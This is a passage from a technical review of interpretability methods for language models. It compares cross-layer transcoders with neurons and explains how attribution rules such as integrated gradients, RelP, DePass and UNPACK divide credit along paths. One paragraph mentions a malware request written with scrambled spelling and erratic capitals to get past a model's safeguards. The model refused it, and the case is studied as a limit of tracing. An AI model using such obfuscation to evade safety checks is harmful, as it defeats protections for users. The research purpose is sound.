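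Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) improved the average completeness and replacement scores more than any other change of method over a larger set of ordinary text prompts. Larger dictionaries also helped a lot, with diminishing returns. These averages are a good reason to use CLTs to find candidate mechanisms, but they aren't evidence that the model itself uses the shorter paths, because both scores measure how much of the graph runs through features rather than errors.

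### Missing features

When a dictionary lacks a mediating feature, the direct path's share of the effect rises, as with the missing "Texas" feature. Longer paths run through more features, any of which could be missing, so gaps in a dictionary generally make effects look more direct than they are.

In the worst case, almost nothing is left to trace. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and erratic capitals to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active where its answer began. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what in the request had activated those features. Poor reconstruction is unsurprising here because the text is so unlike the transcoder's training data. Yet people studying safety would most like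 to explain how models respond to this sort of text.

A low replacement score is a sign of such gaps, but there is no comparable sign when the features reconstruct the model well and people describe them badly. Ameisen and colleagues say their descriptions are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature fires. When they studied addition, they could check a feature against every pair of two-digit numbers, and they found they had mistaken a "_6 + _9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5. The wrong label didn't change the edge weights, but it would make a path seem to reach the sum one step too early.

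### Features that are too narrow

Dictionaries can also divide a concept more finely than the researcher wants, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became less general as the transcoder grew. So although a larger dictionary leaves less in the error nodes, it spreads one step over more features.

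Splitting one feature into several doesn't change the sum over all paths, as long as their combined output matches the original feature's, but it can change which paths remain after pruning. A single mediating feature with 20% of the influence will almost certainly survive, but if ten features carry 2% each, several may fall below the cut-off. The effect then looks more direct in the pruned graph than in the full one. Splitting also makes prompts hard to compare, because two prompts may use the same intermediate step but have no mediating feature in common.

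Researchers group similar features into supernodes, but features that look similar can affect the output differently. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability research, gives a recent example with a prompt that asks for the colour of grass. Several of the active CLT features fire on the word "green" and in contexts related to green. Groups like this often contain features with different causal effects, even when their top examples and the tokens they promote look much the same. A supernode based only on labels can therefore combine steps that belong on separate paths.

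Absorption is a related problem that affects the direct share more. It occurs when a general feature doesn't fire in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. On a prompt about Chicago, the graph could show a path from "Chicago" through this general feature to the output. If New York replaced Chicago in the prompt, the "New York" feature would write the city information directly, and the path would skip the general feature. The two graphs would then differ even if the model treats both cities the same way.

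The same doubt applies in principle to the Dallas case. If a "Dallas" feature had learned to write everything that "Texas" writes, the two-step path would have looked like plain recall. Lindsey and colleagues found a separate "Texas" step, so absorption can't have removed it entirely, but it could still account for part of the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin". A smaller dictionary might reduce both splitting and absorption, but it would capture less of the model. Other researchers have proposed "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, and Ameisen and colleagues think some such hierarchy is probably necessary.

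### Features that stay silent

Suppressed features, such as the "can't answer" features described earlier, can also distort path shares. Suppose the features for a well-known name contribute −5 to the pre-activation of a "can't answer" feature, and its other inputs contribute +3. The sum is −2, so the "can't answer" feature is inactive and no path runs through it. Suppose also that the name features directly raise the answer's logit by 1, and that the "can't answer" feature would lower that logit by 1 per unit of activation.

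In the graph, the name features have an effect of +1 on the answer's logit, all of it direct. But if a researcher sets them to zero, the pre-activation of "can't answer" rises to +3, the feature switches on (assuming its threshold is lower than that), and the answer's logit falls by 4 instead of 1. Three-quarters of that drop comes through a path that isn't in the graph. The edge weights are still correct for small changes around the recorded run, which wouldn't have switched the feature on.

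Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person such as Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works if the researcher already suspects what to contrast. Otherwise, the researcher has to search tens of millions of inactive features, nearly all of them irrelevant. For future work, Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that a single ablation would switch on. Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because methods that keep only the connections between features that are often active together will discard a connection through which one feature reliably suppresses another.

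### Returning to neurons

Many of these problems disappear when the nodes are neurons. Neurons are the model's own parts, so there is no dictionary to train and no reconstruction error to put in error nodes. A path is direct if it passes through no other neuron. Ameisen and colleagues note that the rest of their method can still teach us something useful with neurons in place of transcoder features. But when they set all neurons below an activation threshold to zero, the remaining neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder on every measure of readability and reconstruction.

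Arora and colleagues object that this was the wrong test, because a graph built from neurons should keep those with the largest effect on the output, which may not be the most active ones. They also argue that earlier work on circuits should have used the neurons' own activations instead of the coordinates of the vector that the MLP writes to the stream, because the nonlinearity does not act on those coordinates one by one. In the verb-agreement experiment, switching to activations was enough to make the circuits about 100 times smaller.

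The experiment used four sentence templates with 300 training pairs each, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and 40 further pairs for testing. The circuit of about 200 neurons described earlier also passed the reverse test, in which averaging only those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. Arora and colleagues also had to replace the usual attribution rule to get these results, so part of the old case against neurons came from how researchers had ranked them.

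They then tested the edges by scoring each pair of the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in two ways. One score measured the source's total effect on the target, including effects through neurons in between, and the other measured only the direct effect. Circuits built from direct effects were better at every size and recovered over 80% of the model's preference with about 100,000 edges. A likely reason is that total effects count the same influence repeatedly, once on the long edge and again on each shorter edge along the way. This is good support for splitting effects into direct steps, whatever units one uses. However, 100,000 edges are far too many for a person to read, even though the model is only choosing between "is" and "are".

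Arora and colleagues also rebuilt the Dallas graph, this time in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An automatic search found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the model's top answers. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those Lindsey and colleagues found with transcoder features in a different model. Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name other states' capitals.

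The group labels fit some neurons only loosely. According to the automatic descriptions, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds mainly to words ending in "un". The selection also favours readable neurons, because Arora and colleagues left out more than 90% of the neurons the search found. They had removed another 12 by hand before the analysis.

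The paper's best evidence is an experiment on a single neuron in the "say a capital" group. The experiment varied the neuron's activation between zero and twice its usual value across 50 questions about state capitals. On most of the questions, this switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model apparently had the intermediate result but failed to take the second step. The experiment used no learned dictionary, so the "Texas" step can't be an artifact of a transcoder.

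### Are most neurons readable?

A circuit of 200 neurons is only useful if people can tell what the neurons do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people mostly can. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In Cammarata's view, many apparently unrelated uses of a neuron developed from one another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and from there "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activations.

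Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more formally in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's activity into modes, according to which neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others.

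AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested how much could be predicted from them. Using the descriptions, a second model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was strongly active, replacing its real activations with predicted ones repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing it as the best possible repair of this kind. These tests are stricter than reading top examples, which is how people usually label transcoder features. However, they mostly concern strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

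Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came to a similar view by looking at what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both for a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for the author of the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only what activates it, and its automatic description doesn't mention the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

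A node in an attribution graph needs a clear role only on the prompt being analyzed. If the John neuron lies on a path, its outgoing edge shows that it promotes "John", and its incoming edges show whether the Gospel or the password cracker activated it. The graph thus resolves much of the ambiguity that a list of activating texts would leave. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If so, a researcher can read a direct edge in much the same way whether it spans two layers or twenty.

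Shone and Dunlap also found that models recall facts through several interpretable paths. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This suggests that factual recall is readable but spread out, like the parallel routes from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball". If so, no single path will have a large share of the effect. Earlier researchers had concluded that factual recall is unreadable because so many neurons had to be changed.

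### The case for learned features

Defenders of learned features can first point to the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), extended Goodfire's measurement to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token still rose with model size in all four families of dense models, which don't divide their MLPs into experts.

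| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had 235 active features per token. This comparison makes the CLT look better than it is, because its reconstruction error would probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9%. The circuit of 200 neurons also shows that explaining one output doesn't require every neuron the model needs to predict text in general. But if the number of neurons that matter keeps growing with model size, neuron graphs will depend more on grouping and pruning, which can change path shares in the same ways as they do for transcoder features.

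Goodfire's headline figure may also be somewhat generous, because Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared expert that is always on in the model they studied. According to inneratom-ai's calculation, counting that expert raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, although 12% would be enough if all the neurons were ranked together. Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from how the router sorts tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead of the router. Nobody has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

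Weak activations are another point in favour of learned features. Neurons did poorly on them in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, and Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues base their case for neurons mainly on strong activations. An attribution graph sums over everything that reaches a node, so thousands of weak, unreadable inputs could add up to a large part of the total. Discarding them would leave a remainder much like an error node, although a researcher could at least look up what it contains.

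*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata argues that newer architectures have made neurons more readable, so this result may not hold for them. In language models, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that steering a model with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

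The theoretical case for dictionaries rests on polysemanticity. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) make this case in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, but concede that even with a perfect set of features, some of the connections between them would still be interference that does nothing useful or even harms the model's predictions. Better features would make the nodes easier to understand, but would not guarantee that every edge belongs to the model's intended computation.

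A dictionary can score well without having found the model's real features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment where sparse autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions had barely moved from random starting values. If nearly random directions can do that well, a high score is a weak reason to trust one dictionary's split between direct and indirect paths over another's.

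We still lack the most useful comparison, between cross-layer transcoders and neurons chosen by their effect on the output, in the same model and on the same prompts. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, and Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with neurons chosen by activation. The two groups also studied different models. Until someone builds both kinds of graph under the same conditions, we won't know how much of the difference in path lengths and shares comes from the features themselves.

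## How different attribution rules weight the same path

Attribution rules are formulas for dividing credit for a model's output, and different rules can give the same path different weights, even for the same features on the same prompt. Attribution graphs multiply a feature's activation by a derivative. Other rules average derivatives over a range of inputs, pass the output's value backwards in proportional shares, or remove the feature and measure the change.

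### Where the rules have to agree

Suppose a target $t$ depends linearly on a source's activation $a$, so that $t(a) = wa + c$, where $c$ is everything else that feeds the target. Three common rules then give the source the same credit:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient times activation:} \quad & a \cdot t'(a) = wa \\
\text{integrated gradients from zero:} \quad & a \int_0^1 t'(\alpha a)\, d\alpha = a \int_0^1 w\, d\alpha = wa \\
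\text{ablation to zero:} \quad & t(a) - t(0) = (wa + c) - c = wa
\end{aligned}$$

The first rule uses the slope at the current activation, and the second uses the average slope between zero and that activation. The third sets the source to zero and measures how much the target falls.

Every edge in an attribution graph is linear in this sense, so all three rules give it the same weight. Their weights for a longer path also match if every mediating feature stays above its threshold while the source falls to zero.

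The rules can therefore disagree only where the model is nonlinear. The local replacement model is nonlinear only at the features' thresholds. The original model is also nonlinear in its attention patterns, its normalisation and any MLPs that have not been replaced.

Two researchers can also disagree because they use different baselines. A baseline is the value that stands for the source being absent. With a baseline of $b$ instead of zero, all three rules give $w(a - b)$. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 2 gets a credit of 6 with a baseline of zero, but no credit if the baseline is taken from a second prompt on which its activation is also 3.

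### Gradients with and without stops

For a unit $v$ and an output $m$, such as a logit, the gradient-times-activation score is

$$v(x) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

One backward pass gives this score for every unit. As with edge weights, a plain derivative combines direct and indirect paths, while a derivative stopped at the MLP outputs keeps only the direct effect. In the earlier example with four paths, the source's score is 1.12 with the plain derivative and 0.60 with the stopped one.

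Both versions have drawbacks for ranking units. Suppose $s$ activates $m_1$, which raises a logit by 1, and $s$ has no other effect. Plain gradients give both units a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the actual effect. Stopped gradients give $m_1$ a score of 1 and $s$ a score of 0, even though $m_1$ would be inactive without $s$. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranks neurons by stopped gradients. It acknowledges that neither choice is clearly unbiased, but in one model the two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons.

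Adding up plain scores without double counting requires a set of units that the whole effect must pass through, with no unit downstream of another. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) calls this a complete cut. The features of the residual stream at a single layer, together with their reconstruction errors, form a complete cut. Stopped scores instead add up separately for each target, like the incoming edges in an attribution graph.

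Gradients can also stand in for experiments. In activation patching, a researcher replaces a unit's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and reruns the model. Attribution patching estimates the results for all units at once. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, write the estimate for a component $n$ as

$$\left(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\right)^{T} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n},$$

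where $\mathcal{L}$ is the measured output and the gradient is the one on the original prompt. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that the slope on the original prompt holds all the way to the patched value, which can be badly wrong in a deep model.

### Saturation and thresholds

The output $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ levels off at 1. When both inputs equal 1, their sum is 2, which is above the cap, so the slope is zero and gradient times input gives each input no credit. Ablation also gives each input zero, because the other input is enough to keep $y$ at 1. Integrated gradients averages the slope as both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each input gets 0.5. A proportional rule, which divides the output according to how much each input supplied, also gives each 0.5.

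All of these figures are correct, but they describe different things. Removing one input changes nothing, even though the two inputs together produce the output. Similarly, if either of two routes in a language model could produce the answer alone, ablating them one at a time would make both look useless.

The second example is a JumpReLU unit with an input of 2 and a threshold of 0.5. Its output is 2, and both gradient times input and ablation give 2. Integrated gradients give only 1.5, because the slope is 0 until the input reaches 0.5 and 1 after that. The missing 0.5 is the jump in output at the threshold, which the slopes on either side don't include, so using more integration steps doesn't recover it.

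An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 has the same slopes as this unit everywhere except at the threshold, but its output is 1.5. A rule that uses only slopes gives both units the same attribution. Gradient times input matches this unit's output, and integrated gradients match the ReLU's output.

| Rule | Each input of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | JumpReLU unit | ReLU with bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 | 2 |
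| Ablation of one input | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Proportional shares | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Thresholds have the same effect on whole paths. In the earlier example, "Dallas" supplies 1.6 of the 2.0 units of activity in "Texas", another node supplies 0.4, and "Texas" raises the logit for "Austin" by 1 per unit. Suppose the "Texas" feature has a threshold of 0.5. Gradient times activation gives the path through "Texas" a weight of 1.6. Ablating "Dallas" leaves "Texas" with an input of 0.4, which is below the threshold, so its activity falls from 2.0 to zero and the path's effect is 2.0. Integrating the gradient as "Dallas" rises from zero to its actual value gives 1.5, because the gradient is zero until the input to "Texas" reaches 0.5.

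The direct path from "Dallas" contributes 0.6 under all three rules. If these were the only two paths, it would account for 27% of the total with gradient times activation, 23% with ablation and 29% with integrated gradients. The rules would differ more if "Texas" were closer to its threshold, since ablating a minor input could then switch off the whole feature.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

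For a function $f$ of several inputs, integrated gradients give input $i$ the credit

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $x$ is the actual input and $x'$ is the baseline. In practice, researchers approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points on the straight line between the two.

The credits sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, derive it from the chain rule. At each point on the line, each input contributes to the output's rate of change by the output's slope with respect to that input times the rate at which the input changes. Adding up these contributions over all inputs and along the whole line gives the total change in the output. The derivation fails if the output jumps, which is why the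 credits fell short of the total change for the JumpReLU unit.

Sarpong and Commey use the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1) to show how much an input's credit depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets a credit of 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second input changes.

Zero is a natural baseline for a sparse feature because it means the feature is inactive. Its meaning is less obvious for a neuron or a word's embedding. Arora and colleagues use a matching sentence as the baseline where they have one, and zero otherwise. With a matching sentence, only units whose activity differs between the two sentences can receive credit. If the sentences begin "The parents" and "The parent", this isolates the units that track singular and plural, and leaves out any that are equally active in both, even if predicting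 a verb at all depends on them.

### Three versions for units inside a model

To apply integrated gradients to a unit inside the model, one must also decide what to vary. Arora and colleagues vary the unit's own activation:

$$\Delta v \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m(\text{do } v = v_\alpha)}{\partial v}\, d\alpha,$$

where $v_\alpha$ moves from the baseline activation to the actual one, and $\Delta v$ is the difference between them. If $v$ is the only unit that moves and there are no jumps, this integral equals the change in $m$ from patching that one unit. It would therefore give each input of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ a credit of 0, since the other input stays at 1. Moving all the units of a layer together would give 0.5. Two papers can thus both report "integrated gradients" and mean rules that disagree about redundant units.

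*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) varies the model's input instead. It averages the gradient with respect to the unit over the points on the line, then multiplies that average by the total change in the unit's activation. A variant called expected gradients samples random points on the line, which gives the same result on average.

The third version, conductance, multiplies the gradient at each point by how fast the unit is changing there:

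$$\text{Cond}_h = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h} \frac{dh}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

The conductances of all neurons in a layer sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ if every path from input to output passes through that layer. The average-gradient version doesn't guarantee this. For example, let $h = x^2$ and $y = h^2$, with $x$ rising from 0 to 1. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $h$ averages 2/3 and $h$ changes by 1, so the average-gradient version gives 2/3. Conductance gives 1, the actual change in $y$, because it gives more weight to the later part of the line, where $h$ rises fastest and the gradient of $y$ with respect to $h$ is largest.

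### The route from the baseline

A straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. For any smooth route $r(\tau)$ that leaves the baseline at $\tau = 0$ and reaches the input at $\tau = 1$, input $i$ gets

$$\int_0^1 \dot{r}_i(\tau)\; f_i\big(r(\tau)\big)\, d\tau,$$

where $\dot{r}_i$ is the speed at which that input moves and $f_i$ is the slope of $f$ with respect to it.

The total credit depends only on the route's endpoints, but how it is divided among the inputs depends on the whole route. Suppose $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, and we raise $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and then do the same with $x_2$. The output reaches its cap before $x_2$ changes, so $x_1$ gets a credit of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Raising $x_2$ first reverses these credits. The straight line is a popular compromise because it treats interchangeable inputs alike, but Sarpong and Commey point out that it can pass through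 inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the model's gradients may be unreliable.

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, use this freedom to separate direct effects from indirect ones. They study models that make predictions from the activity of genes, some of which regulate others. Suppose a model $F$ uses only gene 2, whose activity $x_2 = g(x_1, \tau)$ depends partly on gene 1 and partly on the position along the route. The chain rule then splits the integral in two:

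$$\int_0^1 F'(x_2)\, \dot{x}_2\, d\tau = \int_0^1 F'(x_2)\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial \tau}\, d\tau + \int_0^1 F'(x_2)\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_1}\, \dot{x}_1\, d\tau.$$

The first term on the right is gene 2's direct credit, and the second is gene 1's indirect credit. If $F = x_2$, both genes rise from 0 to 1, and gene 1 accounts for 0.6 of the rise in gene 2, then gene 1 gets 0.6 and gene 2 gets 0.4. Ordinary integrated gradients would give gene 2 the full credit of 1.

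This basic formula covers only indirect effects with one intermediate step, but Michiels and colleagues also extend it to longer ones. Their method needs a causal graph of the inputs and a second model that predicts each gene from those that regulate it. It also gives credit to inputs that $F$ does not use, which ordinary integrated gradients never do. That is useful for finding the cause of a biological response but confusing for someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses. An attribution graph does not require choosing between explaining the world and explaining the model, because its causal links are steps in the model's computation, not assumptions about the world.

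### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output's value and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. In its simplest form, each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}.$$

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the method divides up the output's existing value rather than measuring how the output would respond to a change.

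Conserving the total in a transformer takes a special rule for each kind of nonlinear operation. RelP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, combines these:

| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the denominator constant |
| Activation function of the form $x\,\Phi(x)$, such as GELU or SiLU | Hold the factor $\Phi(x)$ constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
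| Product of two signals, as in a gated MLP | Pass half of the gradient to each |
| Linear layer | Use gradient times input, or a variant that reduces noise or favours positive contributions |

Normalisation shows why the special rules are necessary. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the gradient-times-input credits of its entries must sum to zero. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, makes the first entry 0.6. Gradient times input credits the two original entries with +0.384 and −0.384 for this value. If we hold the 5 constant, the credits are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the correct total. But this ignores the second entry's effect on the first. Setting the second entry to zero would raise the normalised first entry from 0.6 to 1.

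For activation functions, RelP replaces the slope at the current point with the slope of the line from the origin to that point. SiLU turns an input of 1 into about 0.73, but its slope there is about 0.93. Gradient times input therefore gives a credit of about 0.93, while RelP gives about 0.73, which matches the output. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs equal to 1, RelP's approach gives a slope of 0.5, so each input gets a credit of 0.5.

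The rule for products halves the gradient to prevent double counting. If a gated MLP multiplies 2 by 3, gradient times input gives each factor a credit of 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the product. Halving the gradient gives each factor 3, as do integrated gradients from a zero baseline. Ablation gives each factor 6, since setting either one to zero removes the whole product.

RelP scores a component with the attribution patching formula, but replaces the gradient with the coefficient that these rules produce. It still needs only one backward pass. On a task in GPT-2 Large, this change raised the correlation between the scores for MLP outputs and the activation patching results from 0.006 to 0.956. When RelP compares two prompts, however, its scores need not add up to the difference between the outputs, because the rules conserve the output's value on one prompt and the linear approximation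 behind them may not hold on the other.

Attribution graphs treat attention and normalisation the same way RelP does. The two differ mainly in how they handle the MLPs, which attribution graphs replace with features and RelP keeps. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that RelP and a method based on integrated gradients select units from different layers, so the choice of method can change a circuit's overall shape.

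A path's weight depends on the choice of output under every rule. *ADAG* applies RelP to the sum of the five highest logits, so a neuron that raises all five equally gets substantial credit. It would get none if the output were the difference between two of those logits.

### Following contributions forwards

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that credit can also be assigned forwards through the model. It splits the model's state at each token into components that add up to it, for example one for each word of the prompt. It then runs the rest of the model on all the components in parallel, with attention and normalisation frozen as in an attribution graph, so that both act on each component separately.

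At an MLP, the method divides each neuron's output among the components. If component $m$ contributes $a_m$ to the neuron's input, its share of the output is

$$\frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}.$$

The shares sum to 1, so the components still add up to the model's exact state after every layer. After the last layer, each component's contribution to a logit is its dot product with the token's unembedding vector, and these contributions sum to the logit.

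The shares can be wrong even though their total is exact. If one component contributes 2 to a neuron's input and another contributes nothing, the formula gives the second component 12% of the neuron's output. If the components contribute 3 and −1, the second still gets about 2%, although it lowered the neuron's input. A proportional rule would give shares of 150% and −50%, which are awkward but show that the second component opposed the first. The shares also depend on how finely one divides the state. In the first example, splitting the component that contributes 2 into two equal halves would lower its combined share from 88% to 84%.

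Following whole vectors lets a researcher measure their contribution to anything the model represents, not only to a logit. Hong and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts that contained false statements, which cut its accuracy on factual completions from 58% to 10%. They then masked the words that contributed most to a direction associated with untruthful text, which raised accuracy to 43%. An earlier method that masked the same number of words reached 26%.

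DePass doesn't separate direct from indirect effects on its own. By the last layer, a source's component contains both what the source wrote and the share of later neurons' output that the formula assigned to it. Measuring how much of the contribution was direct would require tracking these two parts separately throughout.

### Dividing credit without gradients

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, object that different rules give different relevance scores, with no way to say what a score means or which rule is better. Their method, UNPACK, instead treats both attention heads and MLPs as lookups. Each computes scores, turns them into weights and uses those weights to sum stored values. The entries being looked up are positions in the text for an attention head and neurons for an MLP.

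UNPACK first measures how much each component writes directly towards the target logit. It then works backwards by repeating two steps. It divides a component's credit among its entries according to how much each contributed to the component's output in the relevant direction, then divides each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced it. For a neuron, those are the components that contributed to its input. For an attention head, UNPACK splits the credit equally between the query, the key and the value, so it also assigns credit for where the head attends. It stops when all the credit has reached the words of the prompt.

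Like net shares, proportional shares become unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4, the sum is 1 and the shares are 500% and −400%, and such factors would multiply over many layers. UNPACK therefore divides by

$$\text{sign}\left(\sum_i r_i\right) \cdot \max\left(\left|\sum_i r_i\right|,\; \beta \sum_i |r_i|\right), \qquad \beta = 0.8,$$

where the $r_i$ are the contributions. In the example, the divisor is 7.2 instead of 1, and the shares become 69% and −56%. They now add up to only 14%, so most of the credit disappears at this step. Chen and colleagues describe the total as conserved up to this adjustment, but the loss can be large wherever strong inputs oppose each other. The equal three-way split in attention is also a convention. A head whose output depended almost entirely on what it copied would still pass two-thirds of its credit to the query and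 key. Chen and colleagues report that their results were stable across the alternatives they tried, but UNPACK replaces the choices behind relevance rules with other choices and doesn't eliminate them.

Credit in UNPACK measures contribution, not causal effect. The difference was tested on prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Alice". UNPACK ranked highly the attention heads that earlier experiments had identified as responsible, but it also gave a lot of credit to components in the first layer. On control prompts where no name was repeated, the heads known to matter in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources of credit 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first-layer components appeared about as often as before. The first-layer components seem to contribute to every prompt in the same way, so their high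 credit reveals little about this task. Finding this out required a second set of prompts, which isn't always available.

### Integrating over steering strength

The rules so far explain an output on a given prompt, while *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* explains the effect of an intervention. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the internal state of Google's Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They wanted to know which features carried the vector's effect to the answer.

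If $s$ is the strength of the added vector and $L$ is the measured output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sum_f \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_f} \frac{\partial A_f}{\partial s} + \text{error term},$$

where the sum runs over the features $f$ in a complete cut and $A_f$ is a feature's activation. A feature scores highly only if it responds to the steering and also affects the output. Either factor alone can mislead, since some features respond strongly but have little effect on the answer, and others affect the answer but don't respond.

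A gradient at a single strength isn't enough here. The researchers found "gate" features that promote the answer "No". These are most active without steering, and their activity falls when the vector is added in either direction. Near the top of such a curve, the slope is a poor guide to how far the activity will eventually fall. They therefore integrate from zero to the full strength and divide by the total change in the output, $\Delta L$:

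$$\text{node importance} = \frac{1}{\Delta L} \int_0^s \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_f} \frac{\partial A_f}{\partial s'}\, ds'.$$

This is conductance with steering strength in place of position on a line between two inputs. Across a complete cut, the importances and the error term sum to 1. The weight of an edge from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ has one more factor:

$$\text{edge weight} = \frac{1}{\Delta L} \int_0^s \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_d} \frac{\partial A_d}{\partial A_u} \frac{\partial A_u}{\partial s'}\, ds'.$$

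Each strength step takes about as much compute as four forward passes, regardless of the number of features. Computing edges takes an additional pass for each source or target, so the researchers compute them only for the most important features. The gate feature they had already identified through ablation was prominent in the resulting graph for "bread".

These weights can't be compared directly with those of an ordinary attribution graph, because a feature that strongly supports the answer "No" gets no credit if steering leaves its activity unchanged. Dividing by $\Delta L$ also makes the importances unstable when steering barely changes the output, the same weakness that net shares have. If the features have thresholds at which their activity jumps, the integral can miss part of the effect, as it did for the JumpReLU unit.

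## Testing paths by changing features in the original model

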